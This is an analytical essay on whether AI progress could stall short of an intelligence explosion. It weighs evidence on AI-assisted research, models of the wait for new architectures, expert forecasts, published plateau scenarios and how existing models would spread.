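In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that, without much better evidence, people should not take seriously the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and questions only the growth that is supposed to follow.

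His first reason is that hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a fixed date, is so unusual that claiming it requires more evidence than a few suggestive considerations. In one such model, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Rapid growth also tends to level off. A 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed.

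Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies developed more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they developed fewer than one. In computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think that the same is probably happening in AI research, according to Noah Smith's essay *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

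This second argument is weaker than it seems, because ideas can get harder to find even in an explosive loop. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't show that r is below 1. Chip capacity, for example, doubled about 21 times over a period in which the research effort needed to keep it doubling every two years grew about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That implies an r of about 5, so progress would have sped up enormously if chips could have done the research themselves. An r for labour alone would be lower, because the effort figure includes spending on equipment.

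The objection about the burden of proof is harder to answer. An explosion requires r to stay above 1 through many doublings, but economists have tested their models mostly on industries that grew by a few per cent a year. Ending a plateau would require much less, because AI would only have to start improving again at a noticeable rate, not become a thousand times as intelligent as people.

### What the AI companies have measured

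The companies have the best data on how much AI contributes to research, and they have published some of it. In the table, the share of work that Claude completes comes from Chan and colleagues, the engineers' estimate from Cunningham and colleagues, and the other figures from Naam's essays.

| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision | Anthropic | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
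| Productivity gain from using Claude | Anthropic, by asking its engineers | About 4 times |
| Success without human help on research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes | OpenAI | 86% |
| Length of research task at which models succeed 80% of the time | OpenAI | About 15 minutes, from January to July 2026 |
| Experiments per researcher | OpenAI | 1.6 times as many, with 124 times as many tokens |
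| Length of software task at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time | METR | About 3 hours |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things, so Anthropic's large apparent lead may not be real. Anthropic counts work that people supervise, whereas OpenAI's success rates exclude any task in which a person had to step in. Naam points out that Anthropic's own data contained no case in which AI completed a research task entirely by itself. The companies also divide their work into tasks differently, so 26 per cent of one company's work can't be compared with 86 per cent of the other's.

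If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps people with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, if checking Claude's work takes up much of the time saved.

The gap between OpenAI's 15 minutes and METR's three hours is more informative. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while research inside a company is messier. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate how much research AI can do alone. He also notes that July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of 2026. That could mean models had stopped getting better at research, but researchers may have given them harder tasks as they improved. Experiments per researcher are also an imperfect measure, because a shortage of chips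 would keep the number down however many good experiments the models proposed.

The most direct question is whether AI progress has sped up. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. By November, according to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, it had acknowledged that its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. METR examined the acceleration that began in late 2025 and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Smith explains that outsiders can't check this analysis because it relies on Anthropic's internal index of ability and on non-public data.

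If the acceleration is real, it is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but it would not prove that the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that research can get faster without becoming self-amplifying, for example because every researcher has better tools. A loop can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate.

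### Two ways out of a plateau

A self-sustaining loop could end a plateau if AI did nearly all the research and r were above 1 on the available chips. Developers would presumably be using AI for research when the plateau began, so the plateau would suggest that the loop was still too weak. The loop could grow stronger later as models became cheaper to run, allowing companies to use more of them, and as companies learned which tasks to give them. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements that companies share can also make the industry as a whole self-amplifying even if no single company is.

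Such a recovery might look unimpressive for years. In the earlier case with r at 1.2, if the first doubling of efficiency took two years, the pace would then take nearly eight years to double.

The loop would also have to address whatever caused the plateau. If progress had stopped because chips or money ran short, more efficient software would make up for the shortage, and ability could rise again. But if larger models no longer got better, even rapid gains in efficiency would only make the same abilities cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues also note that efficiency can accelerate while ability stays under a ceiling.

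Automated research could still end that kind of plateau by finding a new architecture. This doesn't require r to be above 1, because a single discovery may be enough. Suppose one research project in 10,000 would lead to such a discovery. People completing 1,000 projects a year would take ten years on average to make it, while automated researchers completing 10,000 a year would take one year.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, is optimistic about this kind of search. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models have found many results through persistence and broad knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues also think a system built only to raise benchmark scores might accidentally discover something more general, such as a way for models to keep learning while they work.

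Naam doubts that large numbers of agents are much use for conceptual breakthroughs. The lottery calculation may be wrong to treat every project as a separate ticket. Copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so they may try 10,000 versions of the same few ideas. Testing an architecture also takes much more compute than testing a faster piece of code, because the architecture's advantage may appear only in a large training run. In a plateau caused by a shortage of chips, developers could do few such runs, so skill at choosing which ideas to test could matter more than the number of ideas.

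## How long could AI stay below, near or above human level?

The length of a plateau depends on what is holding AI back. If chips are scarce, manufacturers can build more factories, which takes years but is fairly predictable. If an idea is missing, someone could find it next month or in 30 years. AI could also stall at different levels of ability, each with a different bottleneck to overcome.

### Below human level

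AI will stay below human level in most jobs as long as it is unreliable and can't learn on the job. In Hobbs and colleagues' scenario of stalled progress, AI systems in 2030 quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they still invent facts, and people have to write detailed prompts, supply the context and check the results.

Solving only one of the two problems may not be enough, but AI can improve a great deal without solving both. In the OECD scenario of continued rapid progress, systems in 2030 still learn poorly from experience but can do many professional tasks that take people a month.

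Specialists disagree about how much current AI still lacks. The forum essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them, which is hard to reconcile with the measured gains on long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) identified eight limitations with the help of expert interviews. AI Frontiers is more optimistic and considers the largest remaining obstacles, visual processing and continual learning, to be tractable.

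A method that let models retain what they learn from a few examples would probably end this kind of plateau, though developers might manage without one. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, suggests that more pretraining and longer working memories could be enough. That month, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52 per cent thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent thought present methods were enough, and 26 per cent thought they might be.

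### Near human level

Near human level, AI does most well-defined tasks but can't run research alone. People still have to choose the questions, notice when a result is misleading and decide when to give up on an idea. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a milestone in this range, the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AI that reaches this milestone might still be bad at directing research.

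This is probably the hardest level to stay at, because so much AI research consists of programming and testing. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project expects only one to three years between the Automated Coder and AI that beats experts at almost all cognitive tasks. This stage would end when AI had the judgement to direct research and enough chips to test its ideas.

The plateau could last much longer if research budgets stopped growing before AI developed the judgement it lacks. 80,000 Hours describes how companies might automate all the computer work whose results are easy to check and then have little more to sell. Their revenue would stop growing, open-weight models would catch up, and companies would find it much harder to keep increasing their spending on the research that might produce that judgement.

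Some recent evidence is consistent with AI staying near human level for a long time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. However, the data cover only five months, and task length was still increasing.

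### Above human level

AI could exceed experts in nearly every field without runaway growth if r stayed below 1, so that each doubling of efficiency took longer than the last, or if automated researchers had to wait for chips. Its ability would keep rising for a while, and this would count as a plateau only once growth had almost stopped. In a small-scale example from late 2026, AI achieved a superhuman result in mathematics by helping to prove a hypothesis that experts had failed to prove since 1859, but overall progress did not explode.

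More chips, power stations and factories could remove this bottleneck, but more researchers wouldn't. On Epoch AI's podcast in 2025, Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, estimated that people in the US spend about 30 per cent of their working time on tasks they could do remotely. He thought that automating all cognitive work could raise economic growth to about 10 per cent a year, but that much faster growth would require very large numbers of robots. Yafah Edelman was less sure that robots would take long, because AI could test many designs at once. If Sevilla is right, the stage could last a decade or more, because even a robot industry that doubled its output every year would need ten years to grow a thousandfold.

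### A simple model of the wait

A new architecture could end a plateau at any of these levels. The simplest way to model its arrival is to assume the same chance p every year. The chance that none arrives in n years is then (1 − p)^n, and the median wait is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) years.

| Yearly chance | Median wait | No arrival in 5 years | No arrival in 10 years | No arrival in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
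| 5% | 13.5 years | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 33% | 11% | 1% |

If a new architecture has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, however long researchers have already waited, then after nine years without one the median remaining wait is still 6.6 years.

These figures probably understate the chance of a ten-year plateau, because an invention has to be scaled up before it changes much. OpenAI released GPT-3, the model that made the power of large transformers obvious, three years after the transformer appeared. With a three-year delay, a plateau lasts at least ten years if nothing arrives in the first seven. The chance of that is 70, 48 or 21 per cent, instead of 60, 35 or 11.

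The model also assumes that one discovery is enough. If AI needed separate solutions to all six problems on the forum essay's list, and each solution had an independent 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the median wait for the last would be 21 years. If one invention solved several problems at once, the wait would be shorter.

### What past breakthroughs suggest about the rate

In 1986, researchers popularised backpropagation, a procedure for working out how to adjust each connection in a neural network. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, had its breakthrough 26 years later, in 2012, when such a network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The transformer followed 5 years later, in 2017, and reasoning models 7 years after that, in 2024.

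Laplace's rule of succession offers a rough way to turn so few cases into a rate. It adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, took this rule as its starting point for estimating when AGI might arrive. Here the trials are years and the successes are new architectures:

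- From 1987 to 2026 there were three successes in 40 years, which gives 4/42, or about 10 per cent a year.
- If only deep learning counts as fundamental, there was one success in those 40 years, which gives 2/42, or about 5 per cent.
- From 2013 to 2026 there were two successes in 14 years, which gives 3/16, or about 19 per cent.

All three rates in the table are therefore defensible, and the choice depends mostly on what one counts and when one starts counting. 80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes fundamental advances on the level of deep learning or the transformer, which it expects about once a decade, from new "drivers" of progress, such as reasoning models, which it finds have arrived every one or two years. If any such driver could end a plateau, the chance of a plateau lasting ten years would be below 1 per cent.

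The AI winters are a poor guide to how long good ideas take to appear. The first began in the mid-1970s, when governments lost patience with unfulfilled promises, and the second in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) collapsed. Funding took years to recover each time. Yet researchers still developed methods that later became important. By 1989 they were using backpropagation to train networks to read handwritten digits, and in 1997 others published the LSTM, a neural network for processing sequences.

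80,000 Hours attributes deep learning to ideas from the 1970s and 1980s that had to wait for enough data and fast computers. Much of the 26-year interval was therefore a wait for hardware, which makes it the better precedent for a plateau caused by a chip shortage. The shorter intervals since 2012 would be the better precedent if larger models stopped improving while chips remained plentiful.

Another AI winter would also start with much more funding than earlier ones did. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion a year, and some customers would keep paying even if next year's model was no better.

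### Why the rate may not be constant

To keep a constant rate of discovery, research effort must grow just fast enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. Effort has grown very quickly so far. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the number of machine-learning papers has doubled roughly every two years, according to 80,000 Hours. But not all of those employees do research, and many of the papers have nothing to do with new architectures.

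If effort stopped growing, the yearly chance of a new architecture arriving would fall. If that chance stayed at 10 per cent, a new architecture would arrive eventually, with a 35 per cent chance that none arrived within ten years. If it started at 10 per cent and then fell by a tenth of its value each year, the chance that none arrived within ten years would be 51 per cent, and the chance that none ever arrived would be 36 per cent.

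Help from AI could raise the annual rate at which new architectures are found. If that rate started at 5 per cent and doubled every five years, the chance of waiting at least ten years would be about 34 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the rate stayed constant. Automated researchers could plausibly produce this increase if they didn't all try the same few ideas.

Even if the yearly chance of a breakthrough were constant, its value would be unknown, so the longer a wait has lasted, the more likely it is to continue. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson's model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Someone who thinks yearly chances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent are equally likely should put the chance of ten years without a breakthrough at 35 per cent. If those ten years pass without one, the lower rates become more plausible,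 and the chance of another ten rises to 47 per cent.

### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts estimate when AI will reach a milestone, but the milestones differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, they expected it in 2050, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected it in 2047.

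The largest survey of researchers is by AI Impacts, which collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 1,580 researchers remained in the analysis and that only 10 per cent of those invited had replied. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In the 2016 survey that date was 2061, and in the 2023 survey it was 2047.

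Individual forecasters often give earlier dates. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. Edelman's 2025 estimate at Epoch AI for all cognitive tasks was 2035, with a 90 per cent interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050.

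| Forecaster | Milestone | Even odds by | Implied chance of a long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats nearly all professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | About 80% that it hasn't happened by 2039, 60% by 2050 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 50% that it hasn't happened by 2042 |
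| AI Impacts' respondents | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | 50% that it hasn't happened by 2098 |
| Alexander | AI is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% that it hasn't happened by 2045 |
| Edelman | AI does all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | 2035 | About 5% that it hasn't happened by 2045–2050 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | His median alone gives none |

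The last column of the first row is approximate because it combines the experts' 80 per cent with their conditional dates. "2050" is easy to misread because it is one of those conditional dates. Without the condition, the panel's even odds would fall in the late 2050s.

AI Impacts' two dates are 56 years apart, although a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the results of such surveys depend heavily on wording and that the surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. But AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading companies, who tend to expect AGI soon.

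A late median forecast does not imply a plateau, because AI could keep improving for decades before it reaches a demanding milestone. In 2026, the best model in METR's tests succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about three hours. If AGI required completing tasks that take a person ten years, or about 20,000 working hours, that length would have to double nearly 13 times. If it doubled steadily every two years, AI would reach that level in about 2051.

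The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected steady progress. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success, up from 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened. Early progress was faster than this forecast implied, because before the survey closed a new model could already complete three-hour tasks.

An early median forecast for AGI doesn't rule out a plateau. Alexander still sees a 25 per cent chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2045. He gives several possible reasons for late dates, including a compute shortage from about 2028 and models that can't learn continuously.

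Hardly anyone has asked forecasters directly about a plateau. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) argues that the slowest scenario the institute offered its panel for 2030 already described AGI or something close to it, so anyone who expected AI to stall had no suitable answer. Hobbs and colleagues included a stall among their four scenarios but deliberately gave no probabilities.

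Forecasts have also changed too much to settle the question. Experts polled for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050, close to the institute's answer a decade later. Other forecasters have changed their dates by more than a year within months. In late 2026, many of them shortened their timelines again after a METR report on AI's contribution to research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent and warned that some people were overreacting.

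### Does the chance of AGI fall after 2030?

80,000 Hours argues that if AI can't contribute substantially to AI research by about 2028–2032, the chance that it will start to in any given year falls after that. Compute and the research workforce drive progress, and neither can keep growing at its present rate for much longer. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. After one more doubling, AI chip production could grow only as fast as TSMC built factories.

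Those factories need lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, which might support chip production growth of only 20 per cent a year. Even with better chip designs, compute would then grow by about 50 per cent a year instead of three- to fivefold. 80,000 Hours estimates that two years' worth of progress would then take three to five years, or five to seven if the workforce also grew much more slowly.

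Slower growth in compute could lengthen the wait by more than that. Davidson's report allows trials to be counted in units of compute instead of years. If every tenfold increase in compute brings a 20 per cent chance of AGI, then fourfold growth each year gives a yearly chance of about 13 per cent and a median wait of five years. If compute grows by only half each year, the chance falls to about 4 per cent and the median wait rises to nearly 18 years. The AI Futures Project includes slower growth in compute and labour in its forecasts, which is one reason they have a long tail of late dates.

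Assuming no major pause, 80,000 Hours very roughly puts 40 per cent on AI that transforms the world within the next few years, 30 per cent on a later arrival before 2036 and 30 per cent on everything else. On these estimates, if AI did not transform the world in the next few years, there would be even odds that it did so before 2036. 80,000 Hours admits that its numbers can move by 25 points depending on the day.

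High revenue might prevent the fall. TSMC has invested about $150 billion over five years, and AI companies with trillions in revenue could pay for far more factories. They could also pay two or three times as much for electricity, which is a small part of the cost of running AI. But a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories, although an all-out effort to build new ones in the US could restore the supply of chips within a couple of years. 80,000 Hours cites a February 2025 forecast on Metaculus, a prediction platform, of a 25 per cent chance that China would invade before 2030.

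A more basic objection is that slower growth in compute doesn't mean less compute. If the stock of AI chips tripled every year for four years and then stopped growing, researchers would have 81 times as many chips as at the start. If every experiment had the same small chance of revealing a new architecture, the chance of finding one in a given year would be highest after growth ended. That yearly chance would fall only if ideas became harder to find about as fast as the total compute spent on the search grew.

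## What would a plateau world look like?

During a plateau of any length, people would put existing AI to work. The OECD, the UK's Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, have each written detailed scenarios of such a period. In all three sets, people keep finding uses for AI after progress slows. The scenarios differ much more on how many jobs AI replaces and how badly markets react.

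### Six versions of a slowdown

The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues contains two plateau scenarios, "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows". The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains two more, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has a "Plateau" scenario that splits in 2027 into two endings, "A bright winter" and "Decentralised mayhem".

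| Scenario | Cause and date | Left to people | Adoption | Jobs | Markets | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Present methods, inputs or investment reach a limit soon after 2025 | New problems, lasting learning, checking, most physical work | Continues with existing abilities | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Progress Slows | Easy gains run out after 2025 | Defining tasks, important decisions, learning new skills | Easier to adapt AI to an industry | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
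| Slow Burn | Chips, data and present designs hold AI back after 2028 | Strategy, negotiation, relationships, value judgements | Wide but shallow | Fewer junior and routine roles | Correction in 2028, mostly over by 2030 | Modest gains, or a sudden breakthrough |
| Open Frontier | Conflict disrupts the supply of chips after 2028 | Same as in Slow Burn | Deeper, through cheap open-weight models | Layoffs of junior staff and some middle managers | AI developers lose value in 2028 and a wider correction follows | More growth and more job losses |
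| A bright winter | Data and money run short by late 2026, and a huge training run disappoints in 2027 | Long, complex tasks and checking | Steady, until AI is an everyday tool | Most people have time to adapt | AI shares crash in 2027, and optimism returns during 2028 | Not covered (ends in 2029) |
| Decentralised mayhem | The 2027 run succeeds, but cyberattacks then hold progress back | Not covered | Fast, then a public backlash | Not covered | AI shares rise, and security vendors later profit | Not covered (ends in 2029) |

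None of the three organisations gives probabilities. The Government Office for Science left them out of its remit, and the Centre for Future Generations considered including them but decided not to. The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, contributed to the Centre's scenarios and is among the outside experts the UK team thanks for reviews or advice.

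Only "Progress Stalls" and "A bright winter" describe a plateau in the strict sense. The UK team gives AI ability in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" the lowest score on its scale, but even that score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. By 2030 these systems write nearly all code and beat experts at cybersecurity. They can also run errands about as well as a competent human assistant if someone defines the errand clearly. People are still better at choosing goals, and robots still do only repetitive work in places such as factories.

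Particular products could also improve even if general ability stalls. Hobbs and colleagues describe two variants of "Progress Stalls". In one, AI gets better at narrow tasks such as proving theorems or supporting medical diagnoses, but the skill doesn't carry over to anything else. In the other, developers teach AI agents to monitor their own work, so the agents can reliably do simple jobs on a computer.

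AI has almost the same abilities in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but on a scale from 1 to 5, the UK team scores job displacement at 1 in the first and 3 in the second. In "Slow Burn", public opposition is strong, liability law is a problem and companies rarely let AI act alone. In "Open Frontier", companies can cheaply adapt open-weight models to their own needs, and they give the models much more freedom. This difference is a plausible assumption, not a finding. If it is right, knowing exactly where AI progress will stop isn't enough to predict how many people will lose their jobs.

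Young people could suffer even in "Slow Burn", the milder scenario. Software engineering, customer service and accountancy are among the fields most affected, and some employers hire fewer people. This mostly hurts people looking for their first job, and it may never appear in redundancy figures because companies can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. In both UK scenarios, people who lose their jobs often have to accept much lower pay elsewhere, while health and education see little displacement.

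Readers shouldn't treat the number of bad endings as a forecast. In one of them, "Decentralised mayhem", an American company releases the parameters of a powerful model, and outsiders remove its safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It didn't consider those scenarios unlikely, but thought misuse was more relevant to policy.

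### Which assumptions are out of date?

The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues uses evidence up to October 2025. Its "Progress Stalls" scenario assumes that the time horizon on software tasks, at 50 per cent success, doubles only once, from 137 minutes to about 4 hours in 2030. METR's table of January 2026 already included a horizon longer than that, and the Government Office for Science cites 12 hours for February 2026. The limit was low from the start, since the paper itself gives a horizon of 217 minutes for GPT-5.

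The "Progress Slows" scenario assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 30 per cent longer than the last, which gives a horizon of 2 days in mid-2030. A day here is 24 hours, so this means at least 48 hours of work, more than a normal working week. Going from 137 minutes to 48 hours takes about 4.4 doublings, and AI had achieved about 2.4 of them by February 2026.

The same problem affects other abilities. In the OECD's stalled-progress scenario for 2030, AI can do some university-level mathematics, but in 2026 it resolved a research problem open since 1939. Unless AI gets worse, the scenario can no longer happen as described, though the reasoning behind it still applies if progress stops at a higher level.

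The Centre for Future Generations finished its scenarios in April 2025 and expected the stall too early. In its "Plateau" scenario, shortages of data and money prevent companies from training larger models by late 2026, but the largest cloud companies were still rapidly increasing their spending that year. The Centre also assumed that the compute used for the largest training runs would at first grow 2.5-fold a year, half the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, and that this growth would then slow quickly. However, it expected software teams to use AI coding agents routinely by mid-2026, which fits the large share of code that AI now writes at AI companies.

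The UK scenarios have aged best, partly because their slowdown starts after 2028 and can't be checked yet. That is about when several of the estimated limits on computing growth would take effect. Their weakest assumption may be the mild market correction. In "Slow Burn", credit tightens and many start-ups collapse, but large technology companies survive and the UK avoids a recession. The Government Office for Science argues that a crash would probably be less severe than that of 2008, because companies have often paid for AI investment out of retained earnings. But Epoch AI projected that the largest investors would soon spend more than the cash from their operations, and the more they borrow, the more a disappointing model could also hurt their lenders.

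### Better products and lower prices

A company can make AI more useful without a better model. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is an innovation. Diffusion is the process in which people start using such products and then change how they work. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, so developers could still have years of work left after models stopped improving.

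Much of this work would consist of preventing known mistakes. In "A bright winter", for example, scheduling assistants have fixed rules against double-booking. The model may still try to book two meetings for three o'clock, but the calendar rejects the second. This rule doesn't make the model more intelligent, but it may affect whether anyone trusts the model with a diary.

Developers can also get more out of a given level of ability through better training. Hobbs and colleagues cite a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions better. Human raters preferred it to a predecessor 100 times its size.

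Many people might not notice at first that progress had stopped. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 answered 99.6 per cent of questions in a difficult school mathematics competition correctly, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-4o. Yet users on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different models, didn't prefer GPT-5. Most people may rarely ask questions hard enough to show the difference. But users may also have missed GPT-4o's warmer tone, so this is only weak evidence.

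Falling costs could matter more to these users than further gains in ability. Hobbs and colleagues report that the cost of running a model with GPT-3.5's score on a language test fell 280-fold from 2022 to 2024, or nearly 17-fold a year. The drop came from a combination of better chips, better algorithms and smaller models, which may not all keep improving. Chips alone give about 30 per cent more computation per dollar each year. At that rate, the cost of a task would halve roughly every 2.6 years.

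Developers can make a smaller model through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a large one. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, this allows capable models to run on phones and laptops without an internet connection. A doctor could then use one without sending patients' records to another company. In "Slow Burn", most businesses still rent AI through the cloud, perhaps because few want to maintain their own computers.

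Lower costs don't always mean lower prices. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $10 for GPT-5, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that prices may reflect a company's strategy as much as its costs. In a plateau, competition between similar models would lower prices. Developers with large debts might still try to raise them, and a chip shortage would make that easier.

### Would everyone end up with equally good models?

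Open-weight models would have a good chance of catching up if the best closed models stopped improving. The Government Office for Science cites a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models match the ability of closed ones after about three months. The office considers this lag important in a race between developers but almost irrelevant to society's use of AI.

A three-month lag matters more when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 74 per cent as long as those the leader can handle. If they double every two years, the figure is 92 per cent. If the leader stops improving, the follower catches up after three months, provided it keeps improving at its old pace.

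Open-weight models might not keep improving at that pace, because their developers also need money, and those that give their models away could be among the first to lose funding in a crash. The Government Office for Science warns that slower progress doesn't guarantee a smaller lag, although its scenarios do show that pattern. The gap narrows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", while in "Transformation Economy", where rapid progress continues and two American companies dominate, open-weight models are about 18 months behind.

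*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the stronger claim that "meek models", those trained with little compute, will approach the ability of the best models, even if the richest companies increase their compute exponentially faster than everyone else. Its reason is that additional compute brings smaller and smaller gains.

We can test this with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. Suppose two developers both start with Chinchilla's reducible error of 0.25, and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year while the follower's grows 1.4-fold.

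| Years later | Leader's reducible error | Follower's reducible error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 30 | Almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In this calculation, models with small compute budgets do eventually catch up with the leader, but only after a long time. The gap widens for eight years and is still considerable after 16. The leader's compute would have to grow by a factor of about 10^21 by the thirtieth year, and it would run out of money long before then.

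The result also depends on the measure used. Gundlach and colleagues argue that differences in training loss reflect differences in important abilities. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares benchmark scores, which must eventually converge because they have an upper limit, with time horizons, which have no such limit and need not converge.

Suppose a leading model makes a mistake on 0.1 per cent of steps and a follower on 0.2 per cent. By the formula for long tasks, they have a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks of 693 and 346 steps respectively. If both cut their error rates tenfold, those lengths grow to 6,931 and 3,465 steps. The difference in error rates shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points, while the leader's advantage in task length grows from 347 steps to 3,466.

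The argument that meek models catch up is therefore strongest in a plateau, when the leader stops improving by either measure. Suppose the leader stopped improving with 100 times as much compute as the follower. If the follower's effective compute grew 4.2-fold a year, from better algorithms and modest growth in hardware, it would catch up in about 3.2 years.

Rich customers could still buy better results by letting the same model work longer on each task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* reports sharply diminishing returns to this kind of spending on METR's tasks so far, which would limit these customers' advantage. A developer may also keep its customers after its model loses its lead. In "Plateau", the big AI companies sell office software that works smoothly with their own models, hoping customers will find it too much trouble to leave.

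### How quickly would existing AI spread?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI resembles electricity or the internet. New abilities can appear quickly, but people take much longer to build useful products and reorganise their work. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind ability. If they are right, AI could keep changing the economy long after models stop improving.

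Some uses of AI have spread much faster than that. ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 29 per cent of US programmers' Python code in December 2024. Both cases fit a narrower version of the essay's argument. Anyone can try a chatbot without asking permission, and a programmer can often find out within seconds whether code works, but a hospital can't test a new way of prescribing drugs as freely or as quickly.

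We also can't infer much about productivity gains from the number of users. Hobbs and colleagues cite randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which software developers with an AI assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks. In another trial, AI improved completion times by 30 per cent without making the code worse. But a further trial found that experienced developers took about 20 per cent longer with AI in their own areas of expertise, although they believed it had made them faster. These trials tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do. The developers' misjudgement is a more lasting problem, because many companies measure the benefits of AI by asking their staff.

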